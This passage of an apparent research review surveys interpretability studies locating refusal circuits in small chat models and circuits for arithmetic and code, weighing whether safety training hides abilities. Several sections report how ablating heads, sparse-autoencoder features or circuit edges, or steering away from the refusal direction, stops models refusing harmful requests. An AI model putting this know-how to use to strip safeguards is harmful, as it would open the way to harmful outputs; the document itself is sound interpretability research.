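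The first and third of these problems affect *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, September 2026), which looked for refusal heads in six chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. It computed a refusal direction from the models' replies by subtracting the average activation during helpful answers from the average during refusals, then ranked heads by their average write to that direction during refusals. A head that only helps to continue an apology would score well. So would a head that writes the same amount in every reply, because the ranking doesn't subtract what the head writes in helpful ones. In Llama-2-7B, the chosen heads wrote an average of 0.235 on harmful prompts and 0.148 on ordinary ones, so more than half of their write on harmful prompts didn't depend on the harm.

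Whole layers show a similar mismatch. In Gemma-2-9B after supervised fine-tuning, Nguyen and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts were most widely separated, relative to the size of the activations, in layers 27 to 31, but patching had its largest effect in layers 37 to 41.

### From detecting harm to refusing

Chu and colleagues think refusal happens in stages. Harm-detection heads in the early and middle layers pick out the dangerous part of a request, and refusal heads nearer the output turn that signal into a refusal. Some MLP neurons between these two groups of heads write strongly to the refusal direction, and the researchers call them safety neurons.

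The detection heads were identified using 51 pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, which makes one prompt harmful and the other harmless. The heads chosen were those whose attention from the last token of the prompt to that word increased most when the word was harmful. The method relies on attention patterns, which show where a head reads from but not what it does with the information.

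The researchers then tested whether the detection heads drive the refusal heads. They zeroed up to 5% of all heads, starting with the strongest detection heads, and left the refusal heads intact. This sharply reduced how much the refusal heads wrote to the refusal direction. Zeroing the same number of random heads, averaged over ten draws, had little effect. Zeroing safety neurons caused a larger reduction than zeroing the detection heads.

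The random heads and neurons are not matched controls, because the researchers drew them from anywhere in the network. Some would have come after the refusal heads, too late to influence them in the same forward pass. Most random neurons also write little to the residual stream, while the researchers selected the safety neurons because they write a lot to it.

Activation patching gives better evidence. The researchers copied only the detection heads' output from one prompt in a pair to the other and kept everything else before the refusal heads fixed. They then measured how much this closed the gap between the refusal heads' outputs on the two prompts.

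| Model | Harmless output copied into the harmful run (% of gap closed) | Harmful output copied into the harmless run (% of gap closed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.3 | 65.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6 | 70.6 |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.5 | 59.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7 | 18.2 |

In five of the six models, removing the harm signal closed 19.5% to 34.6% of the gap, and inserting it closed 39.4% to 70.6%. Because only the detection heads' output was changed, these results mean that the detection heads influence the refusal heads, and that the two groups aren't merely responding to the same earlier cause. However, most of what the refusal heads write on harmful prompts remains when the harm signal is removed.

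If the refusal heads added up their inputs, the two columns would be equal. One possible reason they differ is that the detection heads are partly redundant, because the refusal heads also receive the harm signal from other components and their output has a maximum. Suppose the detection heads supply 0.6, other components supply 0.7, and the refusal heads' output can't exceed 1. On a harmful prompt the inputs total 1.3, so the output is 1. Removing the detection heads lowers the output to 0.7 and closes 30% of the gap, while adding their signal to a harmless prompt produces an output of 0.6 and closes 60%. These figures are close to the ones for Llama-2-7B.

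Removing the harm signal had little effect on Llama-3-8B. The researchers suggest that the model's path from detecting harm to refusing is more diffuse or partly bypasses the heads they chose. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts was also much smaller in this model.

All of these percentages measure writes to a direction, not how the model replies. The refusal heads' write could change by 30% and every reply could still be a refusal.

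The choice of components doesn't depend much on the particular prompts. When the researchers repeated the search on random samples of 80% of the pairs, the sets of refusal heads overlapped by 79% to 97% on average, depending on the model. Some of this overlap is expected, because any two such samples share most of their prompts.

### Features and dormant backups

Sparse autoencoders allow a finer search, because one head can write many features at once. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t*, looked for features that cause refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They started with features roughly aligned with the refusal direction and narrowed them to those that changed the start of the model's reply when ablated.

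The search found 2,538 features in Gemma and 110 in Llama across 861 harmful prompts. Ablating the features found for each prompt stopped refusal on about 33% of the prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama. Ablating the same number of random active features stopped it on five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama. The chosen features therefore affect refusal, but the search did not explain most refusals in Gemma.

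In each model, about two-thirds of the features (1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama) were silent on the prompts where they were supposed to matter. Setting a silent feature to zero should do nothing, since it is already zero. But when Prakash and colleagues left the silent features out of the ablation, the number of prompts on which refusal stopped fell from about 280 to 103 in Gemma and from about 600 to 372 in Llama. The earlier counts are calculated from the percentages above.

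The likely explanation is that ablating the active features switches on some of the silent ones. This was tested directly by ablating only the active features and recording the rest. In Llama, 74% of the silent features became active, nearly all of them on the token that marks the start of the text. In Gemma, they became active on a wider range of tokens. This is evidence that refusal shows the kind of self-repair earlier work had found in GPT-2's name-copying heads.

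The researchers also turned up the backups on harmless requests. Gemma began to describe meditation as harmful, and turning the backups up further made it refuse to discuss the subject. Llama became less coherent and sometimes repeated the word "no", but didn't clearly refuse. The backups can therefore cause refusal in Gemma, but the evidence for Llama is weaker.

A second search looked for features that interact with the first set. In Llama, ablating only these new features stopped refusal on 330 of 372 prompts. It also switched off 12% of the active features in the first set on average and weakened the others by 81%. The two sets therefore look more like consecutive steps than independent backups. In Gemma, ablating the new features stopped refusal on only eight prompts and had little effect on the first set.

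The number of features isn't a good measure of the size of the refusal mechanism. Features depend on how the autoencoder was trained, and Prakash and colleagues cite work in which two autoencoders trained on the same data shared only about 30% of their features. The feature labels are also uncertain. When three people judged which kinds of harm a sample of the Llama features represented, only 13% of their answers matched the categories the features were active on.

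### Circuits made of connections

A list of heads or features doesn't show which components pass information to each other. Circuit studies therefore often work with edges, the connections between one component's output and a later component's input. A researcher can patch an edge by changing what the later component receives from the earlier one while all other components still receive the original signal.

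Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, used this approach on Qwen2.5-7B. They split the search at layer 15, where they had found an effective refusal direction. They searched separately for the edges that build up the projection onto that direction and the edges that carry the result to the model's output. For comparison, they ran a direct search from input to output.

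The two-stage circuit had 10,699 edges and a faithfulness of 85.6%, just above the adopted threshold of 85%. A circuit of the same size from the direct search reached 71.1%. The direct search needed 21,605 edges, about twice as many, to match the two-stage circuit.

The two circuits also differed in their effect on the model's replies. The unaltered model refused 98% of 64 harmful prompts. It refused 91% when only the two-stage circuit was left intact, and 52% when only the direct circuit of the same size was. Disrupting either circuit cut refusal to 6% or less, so both were necessary, but the direct circuit was not sufficient at this size.

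The first stage supports the idea that refusal passes through a single direction. Just 699 of 260,956 possible edges were enough to rebuild almost all of the projection onto r at layer 15. In a related test, disrupting the 3,000 highest-ranked edges lowered the log-odds of refusal (the logarithm of how likely refusal was compared with compliance) from 4.9 to −9.7, while disrupting random sets of edges left it between 4.5 and 4.7. Then restoring only the layer 15 projection, a single number at each token of the prompt, raised the log-odds to 4.1, recovering 94% of the loss.

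Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also applied the method to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and got a less simple result. Replacing the projection onto a sycophancy direction accounted for only 30% of the behaviour.

The circuit doesn't show how the model decides that a request is harmful, because the search didn't compare a harmful prompt with a harmless one. The researchers created the disrupted runs by removing the refusal direction at every layer, and the search found edges that could restore it. The study also covers only one model.

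In a separate experiment, the researchers steered the model away from refusal and found 8,000 edges that carried the effect to the output. When they blocked those edges, refusal returned to 98%. But steering may act through a path that the model doesn't normally use to refuse, which is another reason why a loss of arithmetic under steering is weak evidence about the ordinary refusal circuit.

#### A circuit of weights

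Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, looked for a circuit they could train. They compared runs in which the same harmful request was followed by the opening of either a refusal or a compliant answer, and located the MLP outputs that contributed most to the difference. The selected weights were concentrated in the early and final layers and overlapped considerably across five kinds of harmful request.

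The circuit contains less than 5% of the model's parameters, but a larger share of the weights the researchers considered. They considered only the weights that carry the MLPs' output into the residual stream, which excluded attention heads, and kept 15% or 20% of the channels. In Llama-3.1-8B, those output weights make up about 23% of all parameters, so 20% of them is about 4.7% of the model.

They then increased refusal of one kind of harmful request by changing only the weights in the circuit. For comparison, they trained the same type of MLP weights without restricting the changes to the circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, training on requests about crime led the model to refuse 84% of harmful requests when changes were restricted to the circuit and 86% when they were not. But false refusals rose to 2.6% with the restriction and 15.4% without it.

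The advantage wasn't consistent. For sexual content in the same model, both versions refused about 64% of harmful requests, but the circuit version had more false refusals (7.2% compared with 3.8%). The circuit was a useful place to strengthen refusal in some cases, but this doesn't show that the original model relied on it, because training can build a new behaviour in any suitable weights.

### Different training, different circuits

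The circuit also depends on how developers teach the model to refuse. Nguyen and colleagues trained each of their three base models with supervised fine-tuning, with the reasoning-augmented version, and with odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). They then patched individual heads and MLPs in the five layers with the largest effects. In the table, components with positive numbers promote refusal and those with negative numbers suppress it.

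| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning | ORPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | One head in layer 30 dominates (−0.33) | The MLP in layer 31 dominates (+0.90) | Effects spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | Heads and MLPs all have similar effects (+0.24 to +0.47) | MLPs dominate, with layer 39 at −0.44 and layer 37 at +0.25; heads have little effect | Heads and MLPs all have similar effects (+0.24 to +0.47) |
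| Qwen3-8B | Late MLPs promote refusal | The MLP in layer 31 suppresses refusal (−0.36) | The MLP in layer 32 (+0.48) outweighs the strongest head (+0.19) |

In Llama, the head in layer 30 suppressed refusal after all three kinds of training, but its effect was stronger after supervised fine-tuning (−0.33) than after the reasoning version (−0.20) or ORPO (−0.15). Ablating this head would probably increase refusal, so ablating every component with a large effect, regardless of sign, would remove some components that promote refusal and others that suppress it.

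In all three models, the reasoning version's refusal direction was less similar to the other two versions' directions than those were to each other. Its circuits were also dominated by MLPs in all three models, although in Qwen the other kinds of training produced such circuits too.

In Gemma, each component closed at least 24% of the gap by itself, so the separate effects of any five add up to at least 120%. Nguyen and colleagues describe this even pattern as redundant, but a fully redundant component should have little effect on its own. This would make more sense if several of the components acted in sequence, so that disturbing any one weakened the final result. Patching them in pairs would help distinguish redundancy from a sequence.

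The rankings for Gemma are also unstable. Resampling the prompts gave a rank correlation between component rankings of only 0.45 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.39 for ORPO, compared with 0.93 for the reasoning version. If all the components have similar effects, a small change in the sample can reorder them. In Llama the correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.81.

The training data may account for part of the difference between ORPO and the other methods. The two fine-tuning versions used 16,000 everyday instructions and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts. The comparison between ordinary and reasoning-augmented fine-tuning is better controlled because both used the same prompts.

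A refusal circuit found in one version of Llama-3.1-8B may therefore be wrong for another. To find out whether safety training has hidden a skill, researchers need to locate the circuit in the model that lost the skill, because a list of attention heads from a published chat model with the same architecture may not be much use.

### Safety refusals and "I don't know"

A model can also decline a question because it doesn't know the answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared these refusals with safety refusals, using 213 sets of four prompts. Each set contains a question the model can't answer, a request it should refuse on safety grounds, and a harmless, answerable version of each, all on the same topic and in a similar format. They tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, along with versions they had trained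 to refuse in both situations.

Son and colleagues computed one direction for each kind of refusal by subtracting the answerable prompts from the refused ones. The two directions were most alike at a layer between a quarter and halfway through each network, where their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. The two kinds of refusal differed more clearly in later layers, with one linked to uncertainty and knowledge and the other to safety and policy. They conclude that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

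With a similarity of 0.75, one kind of refusal can persist when the other is removed. Ablating the safety direction leaves the part of the other direction that is orthogonal to it, which has √(1 − 0.75²) ≈ 0.66 of the original length. This is consistent with the finding by Joad and colleagues that other kinds of refusal often remain after the safety direction is ablated.

Classifiers also transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge questions than the reverse. Son and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish safety refusals from their harmless versions, then tested it on the knowledge questions. It was right 81% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on the knowledge questions was right only 58% to 63% of the time on safety requests. A direction computed from safety refusals may therefore capture more of what the two kinds of refusal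 share. But the classifier results show only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it to refuse.

### Why removing heads can leave refusal intact

The studies above found components whose removal weakens refusal, but another result seems to contradict them. In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) zeroed up to 20 heads in each of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, choosing those that attended most to the system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation). Each model had 39 to 50 refusals, and at most one of them changed.

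The number of heads doesn't explain the discrepancy. Twenty heads are 2% of the total in Llama and Mistral and 3% in Gemma, within the 1% to 5% that Chu and colleagues zeroed.

Redundancy is one explanation. The backup features in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B show that other components can take over. In Llama-3-8B, patching the detection heads' output to its harmless value reduced the refusal heads' write by less than 1% of the gap, which also suggests redundancy.

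The way the heads were selected is at least as plausible an explanation. A head that attends to the system prompt may be processing instructions about tone or format. The harmful content is usually in the user's message, and chat models commonly refuse harmful requests without a system prompt. Chu and colleagues also used attention to choose their detection heads, but they looked for a change in attention when one word was changed to a harmful one, then used patching to test whether the heads had an effect.

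The studies also measured different outcomes. Chu and colleagues measured how much the refusal heads write to the residual stream, while the study that zeroed up to 20 heads counted refusals. The number of refusals can stay the same even when the heads write less.

Chu and colleagues claim that their own circuit is not redundant. They zeroed the highest-ranked components of the whole circuit and tested the models on harmful prompts with added text designed to prevent refusal. When they removed 1% of the components, the share of safe replies fell from 75% to 2% in Llama-3-8B, but only from 54% to 40% in Llama-2-7B. These prompts had already brought the models close to complying, so even a small disturbance could have a large effect. Chu and colleagues don't report a control for this test in which they removed random components instead.

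The test also can't rule out redundancy, because it removed detection heads, safety neurons and refusal heads together, along with any backups among them.

A researcher could separate the two main explanations by zeroing two groups of heads in the same model, one ranked by attention and the other by patching. If refusal stopped only when the heads ranked by patching were zeroed, the selection method would be the problem. If it stopped in neither case, redundancy would be more likely, and the researcher could look for components that became active after the ablation.

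### What the studies measured of general ability

Chu and colleagues compared refusal and arithmetic most directly. In three models, they measured how much the detection heads and refusal heads wrote to the refusal direction on harmful prompts, GSM8K problems and ordinary requests. The table gives the average amount written at the last prompt token.

| Model and heads | Harmful prompts | GSM8K | Ordinary requests |
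| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, detection | 0.065 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 0.235 | 0.117 | 0.148 |
| Guanaco-7B, detection | 0.112 | 0.010 | 0.027 |
| Guanaco-7B, refusal | 0.425 | 0.084 | 0.140 |
| Qwen3-4B, detection | 0.276 | 0.019 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal | 0.976 | −0.054 | 0.259 |

Arithmetic problems produced less refusal signal than ordinary requests in every row. Difficult word problems therefore don't seem to trigger refusal in these models, and there is little evidence that a refusal signal suppresses their arithmetic ability. However, none of the three models was trained for this study, so the result is only weak evidence about a model whose arithmetic got worse after safety training.

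The heads may still matter for arithmetic despite the low signal, because the researchers measured only what the heads wrote along the refusal direction. A head could also add a vector at right angles to that direction that helps with the calculation, and zeroing the whole head would remove that vector too. To check, the researchers would need to zero the heads and measure GSM8K accuracy.

The study tested the models' abilities after strengthening the refusal circuit, not after weakening it. MMLU scores fell by 2.8 to 3.7 points in five of the six models and barely changed in Guanaco-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell by 7.7 points. In Qwen3-4B, doubling the output of the selected heads lowered MMLU accuracy from 72.6% to 70.3%, but tripling the output of the detection heads lowered it to 43.5%. Either these heads also carry information the model needs to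 answer questions, or amplifying any group of heads that much would damage it. The study didn't amplify random heads to test which explanation is right.

Kasliwal and colleagues strengthened refusal of requests about crime in Llama-3.1-8B. GSM8K accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.2%, a drop of 1.2 points (about 16 problems), which is close to the standard error of 1 point. MMLU accuracy rose by 1 point. This suggests that training can strengthen refusal within the circuit without much effect on arithmetic, though removing what the circuit already does could have a different effect.

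Nguyen and colleagues found that the location of an intervention can matter more than its goal. When they steered Qwen3-8B towards refusal, MMLU accuracy stayed fairly stable if they intervened in the late layers where patching had the largest effect, but collapsed if they intervened in the layers where harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart. Refusal and general ability may therefore be easier to separate close to the output, at least in this model.

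Son and colleagues found that the order in which models learned two kinds of refusal affected their general ability. They included GSM8K and MMLU among the tests they used to choose between training schedules. Teaching safety refusal first and "I don't know" second substantially reduced general ability, while the reverse order preserved it, so models can learn both kinds of refusal without this loss. The researchers suspect that teaching safety refusal first suppressed the models' answers more broadly. The models may therefore have retained some of the missing ability, but the researchers didn't ablate the refusal direction to see whether it came back.

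Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu report no test of general ability, so it is unknown whether the model's arithmetic also depends on any of their 10,699 edges.

Some refusal features may also be involved in programming. Most of the features that Prakash and colleagues identified in both models had labels related to programming constructs and punctuation, as did about 31% of the backup features in Llama. They suggest that the features may represent general grammatical structure, or that the labels reflect the text used to produce them. They tested ability only with cross-entropy loss, the logarithm of perplexity, which was slightly higher after ablating the features than after ablating the refusal direction. This measure can miss the loss of a particular skill, and the study doesn't include a programming test such as MBPP.

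## Circuits for arithmetic and code

Whether refusal components also support arithmetic or programming depends partly on which components perform those tasks. Researchers know most about short calculations such as 226 − 68, less about word problems like those in GSM8K, and very little about programming.

### Short sums

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, an early patching study, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) traced how a model answers questions like "What is the sum of 11 and 7?". They worked mainly with GPT-J, a pre-trained model with 6 billion parameters. They ran the model on two questions that differed only in their numbers and copied the output of one MLP, or of one layer's attention, from one run to the other. Copying had large effects at three places: the first MLP at the number tokens, and attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around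 layer 20, both at the last token.

This suggests that attention brings the numbers to the end of the question, where the MLPs compute the result. To check, the researchers paired questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping a component between these questions should matter only if it carries the numbers rather than the result. In the original test, the last-token MLPs in the later half of the network accounted for 40.2% of the summed effect of all MLPs at all positions (on a logarithmic scale). With matching answers, their share fell to 4.4%, while the pattern for attention hardly changed. Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and a version of LLaMA trained on arithmetic gave similar results.

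Stolfo and colleagues patched each layer's attention as a whole, so they couldn't tell which heads moved the numbers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) patched heads individually in the base Llama-3-8B model, using four-token prompts such as "226 - 68 =". Only a few heads mattered, and each copied information to the final position from the position of either one number or the operator. A simple classifier could read the correct answer from the final position only from layer 16 onwards, and the circuit's components in those layers were all MLPs. The whole circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96.

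Within those MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough to produce correct answers. Most of them act as partial rules. One neuron in layer 24, for example, activates strongly on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of answers in that range. Together, such neurons can pick out the correct answer without any one of them identifying it exactly. In a simplified example, if one neuron boosts answers from 150 to 180, another boosts those from 140 to 160, and a third boosts those ending in 8, only 158 is boosted by all three.

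Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by ablating neurons. When they zeroed all the neurons that followed one type of rule, accuracy on sums covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other sums fell less. Then, for each sum, they ablated neurons drawn from all the rules that applied to it. This reduced accuracy far more than ablating the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. This control is stricter than those in most refusal studies because both groups consist of arithmetic neurons.

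If an intervention on refusal also damaged these neurons, the errors should be uneven. About 45% of the important neurons for each operator matter only for that operator, so a model might get worse at subtraction but not at addition. A general tendency to refuse would not easily explain that pattern. GSM8K totals can't show it, but testing the model on a few hundred bare arithmetic problems, sorted by operator and size, could.

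Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama-3-8B got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, more neurons applied to the sums it got wrong, but their combined boost to the correct answer was slightly weaker. Safety training could therefore make the model get some sums wrong by slightly changing the strength of neurons, without removing any.

Training can change this part of a model. Stolfo and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on sums with three numbers, which brought its accuracy to about 40%. The share of the summed effect of all MLPs at all positions that came from last-token MLPs in the later half of the network rose from 13.5% to 24.7%. Taking this measurement before and after safety training would help show whether a loss of arithmetic ability came from a weaker calculation or from a refusal signal that blocked the result.

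### Word problems

A GSM8K problem also requires the model to understand a story and choose the right operations. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) divides this work into stages. If a woman has 16 eggs, uses 3 and then 4, and sells the rest for $2 each, the model first drops details such as names, then forms a plan like (x − y − z) × u, fills in the numbers, and finally calculates 18.

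The researchers ran the main experiments on Llama-3.3-70B, which is too large to count as a small model, but repeated most of them on Gemma-2-9B. The table shows where each stage ends.

| Stage | Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) | Llama-3.3-70B (80 layers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dropping the story's details | Layer 11 | Layer 22 |
| Planning the operations | Layer 27 | Layer 36 |
| Filling in the numbers | Layer 32 | Layer 40 |
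| Calculating | Layer 42 | Layer 80 |

Qu and Gomes placed the boundaries by measuring how similar the residual streams of different problems were at each layer, just before the model answered. They used simple classifiers to help interpret the changes. In Gemma, for example, a classifier could no longer detect names from the story after the first boundary, and the numbers became readable at layer 32.

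There was no such classifier for the plan, because the same plan can take many equivalent forms, so the evidence for it comes from patching. The researchers paired each problem with a version that needed one more operation, then copied the activations at the question's tokens from one version to the other. In early layers, this changed the likelihood of the answer almost as much as changing the question itself. By layer 36 in Llama, the effect had fallen to 0.21, so the model had apparently already extracted the relevant information from the question. In Gemma, the effect fell sharply between layers 11 and 27.

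The similarity measurements cover only problems that the models solved without writing out steps. Gemma solves only 12.5% of the problems this way, compared with 85.9% when it writes out its reasoning, so the boundaries may describe easy problems better than typical ones. When a model writes out its steps, it can also read numbers and intermediate results from its own text, and the later stages become harder to separate.

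#### Heads that plan the operations

When the researchers next added a sentence that was irrelevant to the answer, Gemma's accuracy with written reasoning fell from 85.9% to 55.6%. In each failed solution, they found the point where the model first used the irrelevant number. They then measured how much each planning-layer head's attention to the irrelevant sentence pushed the model towards or away from that mistake. These two groups are the pro-distractor and anti-distractor heads, respectively.

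To find out what these heads do, Qu and Gomes ablated them on problems that lacked the distracting sentence and that the model had solved, so accuracy before ablation was 1. They also doubled the heads' output on problems that included the sentence and that the model had failed, so accuracy before amplification was 0.

| Heads changed | Llama-3.3-70B, solved problems after ablation | Gemma-2-9B, solved problems after ablation | Llama-3.3-70B, failed problems after amplification | Gemma-2-9B, failed problems after amplification |
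| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pro-distractor | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Anti-distractor | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Both groups | 0.02 | Not reported | 0.45 | Not reported |
| Random heads | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

These heads clearly matter for word problems, but the comparison exaggerates how special they are. The random heads came from outside the planning layers, so the comparison doesn't show what removing other heads from the same layers would do. The pro-distractor group is also large, with 134 of the 256 heads in Gemma's 16 planning layers (16 per layer). Removing about half the heads from consecutive layers could ruin a model's reasoning even if the heads were chosen fairly arbitrarily.

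The kinds of errors Llama made are better evidence that the heads help with planning. Two people labelled 60 failed solutions for each group of heads without knowing which heads had been ablated. With both groups ablated, 91% of the failures involved wrong or missing operations, compared with 10% when random heads were ablated. In one problem, a fog bank covers every 3 miles of a 42-mile city in 398 minutes, and the model had to work out how long it would take to cover the whole city. With the planning heads ablated, the model answered 398, the time for just 3 miles. With random heads ablated, it used the right method but made an arithmetic error, answering 5,570 instead of 5,572.

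The amplification results show that an intervention can restore missing ability without targeting refusal. Doubling the output of the anti-distractor heads allowed Llama to solve 51% of the problems it had failed, but doubling the output of random heads also allowed it to solve 19%. This is partly because the test contained only failures, so any change could raise the score but not lower it. The same bias would affect a refusal experiment that tested only problems a safety-trained model got wrong.

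The excess over random heads is 32 points in Llama, which Qu and Gomes put at about four standard errors. The largest excess in Gemma is 15 points. If the published margins are standard errors, as the figure for Llama implies, this amounts to

0.15 / √(0.10² + 0.07²) ≈ 1.2 standard errors

so the evidence for recovery in the small model is weak. That comparison also sets 134 pro-distractor heads against only 74 random ones. The results don't include the effect of amplification on problems the models had already solved, so the net gain is unknown.

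Amplifying the pro-distractor heads also helped, although their direct effect pushed the model towards the mistake. The researchers explain that the original score measured only one path from the irrelevant sentence to the next token, while amplification changed everything the head did throughout the solution. How much a head writes to the refusal direction is a similarly narrow measure of what it does.

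### Matching brackets in code

Small models can also fail at a simple coding task even though they contain components that do it well. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven models close brackets in Python. A typical prompt ends in "print(str(str(454", which needs three closing brackets. All the models have a single token for each run of one to four closing brackets, so each test only requires choosing the right token.

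Rai and colleagues examined what each attention head and MLP neuron contributed directly to the logits. They counted a component as correct on a prompt if it favoured the right token over the other three, and as sound if it was correct at least 70% of the time on more than one version of the task. Most components were accurate on one version at best, and many raised the logits of wrong tokens along with the right one. The researchers argue that errors occur when the combined output of these unreliable components outweighs that of the sound ones.

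One head in layer 30 of CodeLlama-7B was nearly 100% accurate on all four versions, while the full model averaged 96%. The researchers ranked heads by how many versions they handled well and how selectively they raised the right token, then steered the model by multiplying the output of the best ones by between 1.1 and 2. They chose the heads on one set of prompts and tested the result on another. All the models were already at least 99% accurate with one or two brackets, so the table covers three and four. Its steering results are for up to 60 heads.

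| Model | Three brackets, before | Four brackets, before | After steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | About 100% for three; little improvement for four |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | About 100% for both |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | About 100% for both |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | About 100% for both |
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 1% | About 100% for both |
| CodeLlama-7B | 98% | 87% | About 100% for both |
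| Pythia-6.9B | 100% | 83% | About 100% for both |

Some scores jumped from 0% to 100%, possibly because the test was narrow. All 150 test prompts for a given number of brackets were identical except for a three-digit number, so a model that handles one of them will probably handle nearly all of them. Steering strengthened the reliable heads without removing the unreliable ones, so the results show that the models contained a usable signal for the right answer, but they don't identify what had obscured it.

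Amplifying heads that matter for a task can sometimes lower accuracy. In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying ten well-chosen heads raised accuracy with four brackets to about 100%, but amplifying five more, which patching had identified as important earlier in the prompt, cut it to 4%. In Pythia-6.9B, either of two non-overlapping groups of four heads could bring accuracy close to 100%, which shows how much redundancy there can be.

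Matching brackets is only a small part of programming. To write a working function, a model also has to understand the task, choose a method and keep track of variables. Rai and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, to check whether steering harmed this broader ability. With 20 heads amplified, CodeLlama solved one problem fewer, Pythia one more and Llama-2 nine more (28 instead of 19). This test measures the side effects of steering but doesn't identify which components write the functions. Syed and colleagues studied a circuit for completing Python documentation, which is also a narrow task. Neither study provides a circuit for general coding ability that could be compared with one for refusal.

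The same steering method improved arithmetic in some models. Multiplication accuracy rose from 14% to 35% in Pythia-6.9B and from 74% to 80% in Llama-3-8B, but GPT-2 XL still got no additions right. Pythia was never trained to refuse, so steering can recover some ability even when refusal didn't cause the low score.

### What one head can show

Removing a single attention head can eliminate most of a model's arithmetic ability. In an appendix to *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) reports ablating one head that had stood out in his scores for deciding which parts of a reasoning model to prune. GSM8K accuracy fell from 60.4% to 2.6% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and from 68.8% to 1.4% in the 7-billion-parameter version.

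This result is not enough to show that the head does the arithmetic. For comparison, Mishra ablated three random heads from the early layers of each model, one at a time. In the smaller model, none changed accuracy by more than 5 points. In the larger one, two had little effect, but ablating the third lowered accuracy by 45.4 points. Mishra draws no conclusion from the experiment, partly because three heads are too few and partly because he hadn't checked whether the models were reasoning badly or had stopped producing readable answers. He suggests that a proper test would use 10 to 20 random heads from each group of layers and report how often the replies kept the right format.

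The average damage from the three random heads in the larger model was 14.9 points, which was not close to any of the individual results. If most heads hardly matter and a few are critical, a small random sample will usually miss the critical ones and make any chosen head look unusually important. If ablating one head in a refusal study damages arithmetic, the study needs the full range of results from random heads, not just their average.

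Zeroing groups of heads has also produced surprising results. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compared the circuits of the same two DeepSeek models with those of the models they were built from. It then zeroed about five to ten heads at a time and tested the DeepSeek models on AIME problems from 2024.

| Heads ablated | 1.5B model, AIME 2024 | 7B model, AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
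| None | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Heads that appeared with reasoning training | 26.6% | 53.3% |
| Heads found only in the original model's circuit | 30.0% | 53.3% |
| Heads from a circuit for trivia questions | 0.0% | 50.0% |

In the smaller model, the trivia heads mattered far more for competition mathematics than the supposed reasoning heads did. They probably do something the model needs for any answer. In the larger model, all three ablations raised the score, even though none targeted refusal. With 30 questions, an increase from 40.0% to 53.3% is only four more correct answers, so it could easily be noise. Park and colleagues suggest that some heads interfere with finding a solution. Noise or such interference could also explain a modest AIME gain after refusal heads are ablated.

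Which heads researchers identify as arithmetic heads also depends on the score they use. A reasoning model usually states its answer before repeating it on the final line, so predicting that line takes little more than copying. Mishra found that ranking heads by their effect on the final answer was a poor way to identify the heads the reasoning needed. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models scored 27.6 and 32.2 points lower when he used that ranking to choose which heads to delete than when he ranked heads by their effect on the written reasoning.

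His results also complicate the search for individual arithmetic neurons. In the smaller DeepSeek model, ablating one neuron had too small an effect on the written reasoning to measure reliably. Rankings of single neurons from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.06, which rose to 0.78 only when he ablated neurons in groups of 100. Nikankin and colleagues found clear effects from single neurons, but they measured the probability of a one-token answer to a short sum, which is a much more direct test than the average loss over a long solution. A neuron can affect the answer to 226 − 68 without measurably affecting a typical GSM8K solution.

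Mishra also tried to separate components used specifically for reasoning from those that matter for text in general. Ablating the 1% of neurons that looked most specific to reasoning increased the loss on written reasoning by 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the 1% with the highest overall importance. Ablating random groups increased it by less than 0.1. Many of the components used for reasoning therefore seem to be general-purpose, at least in this model. If refusal relies on some of the same components, ablating them could harm arithmetic too.

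### Comparing the locations with refusal

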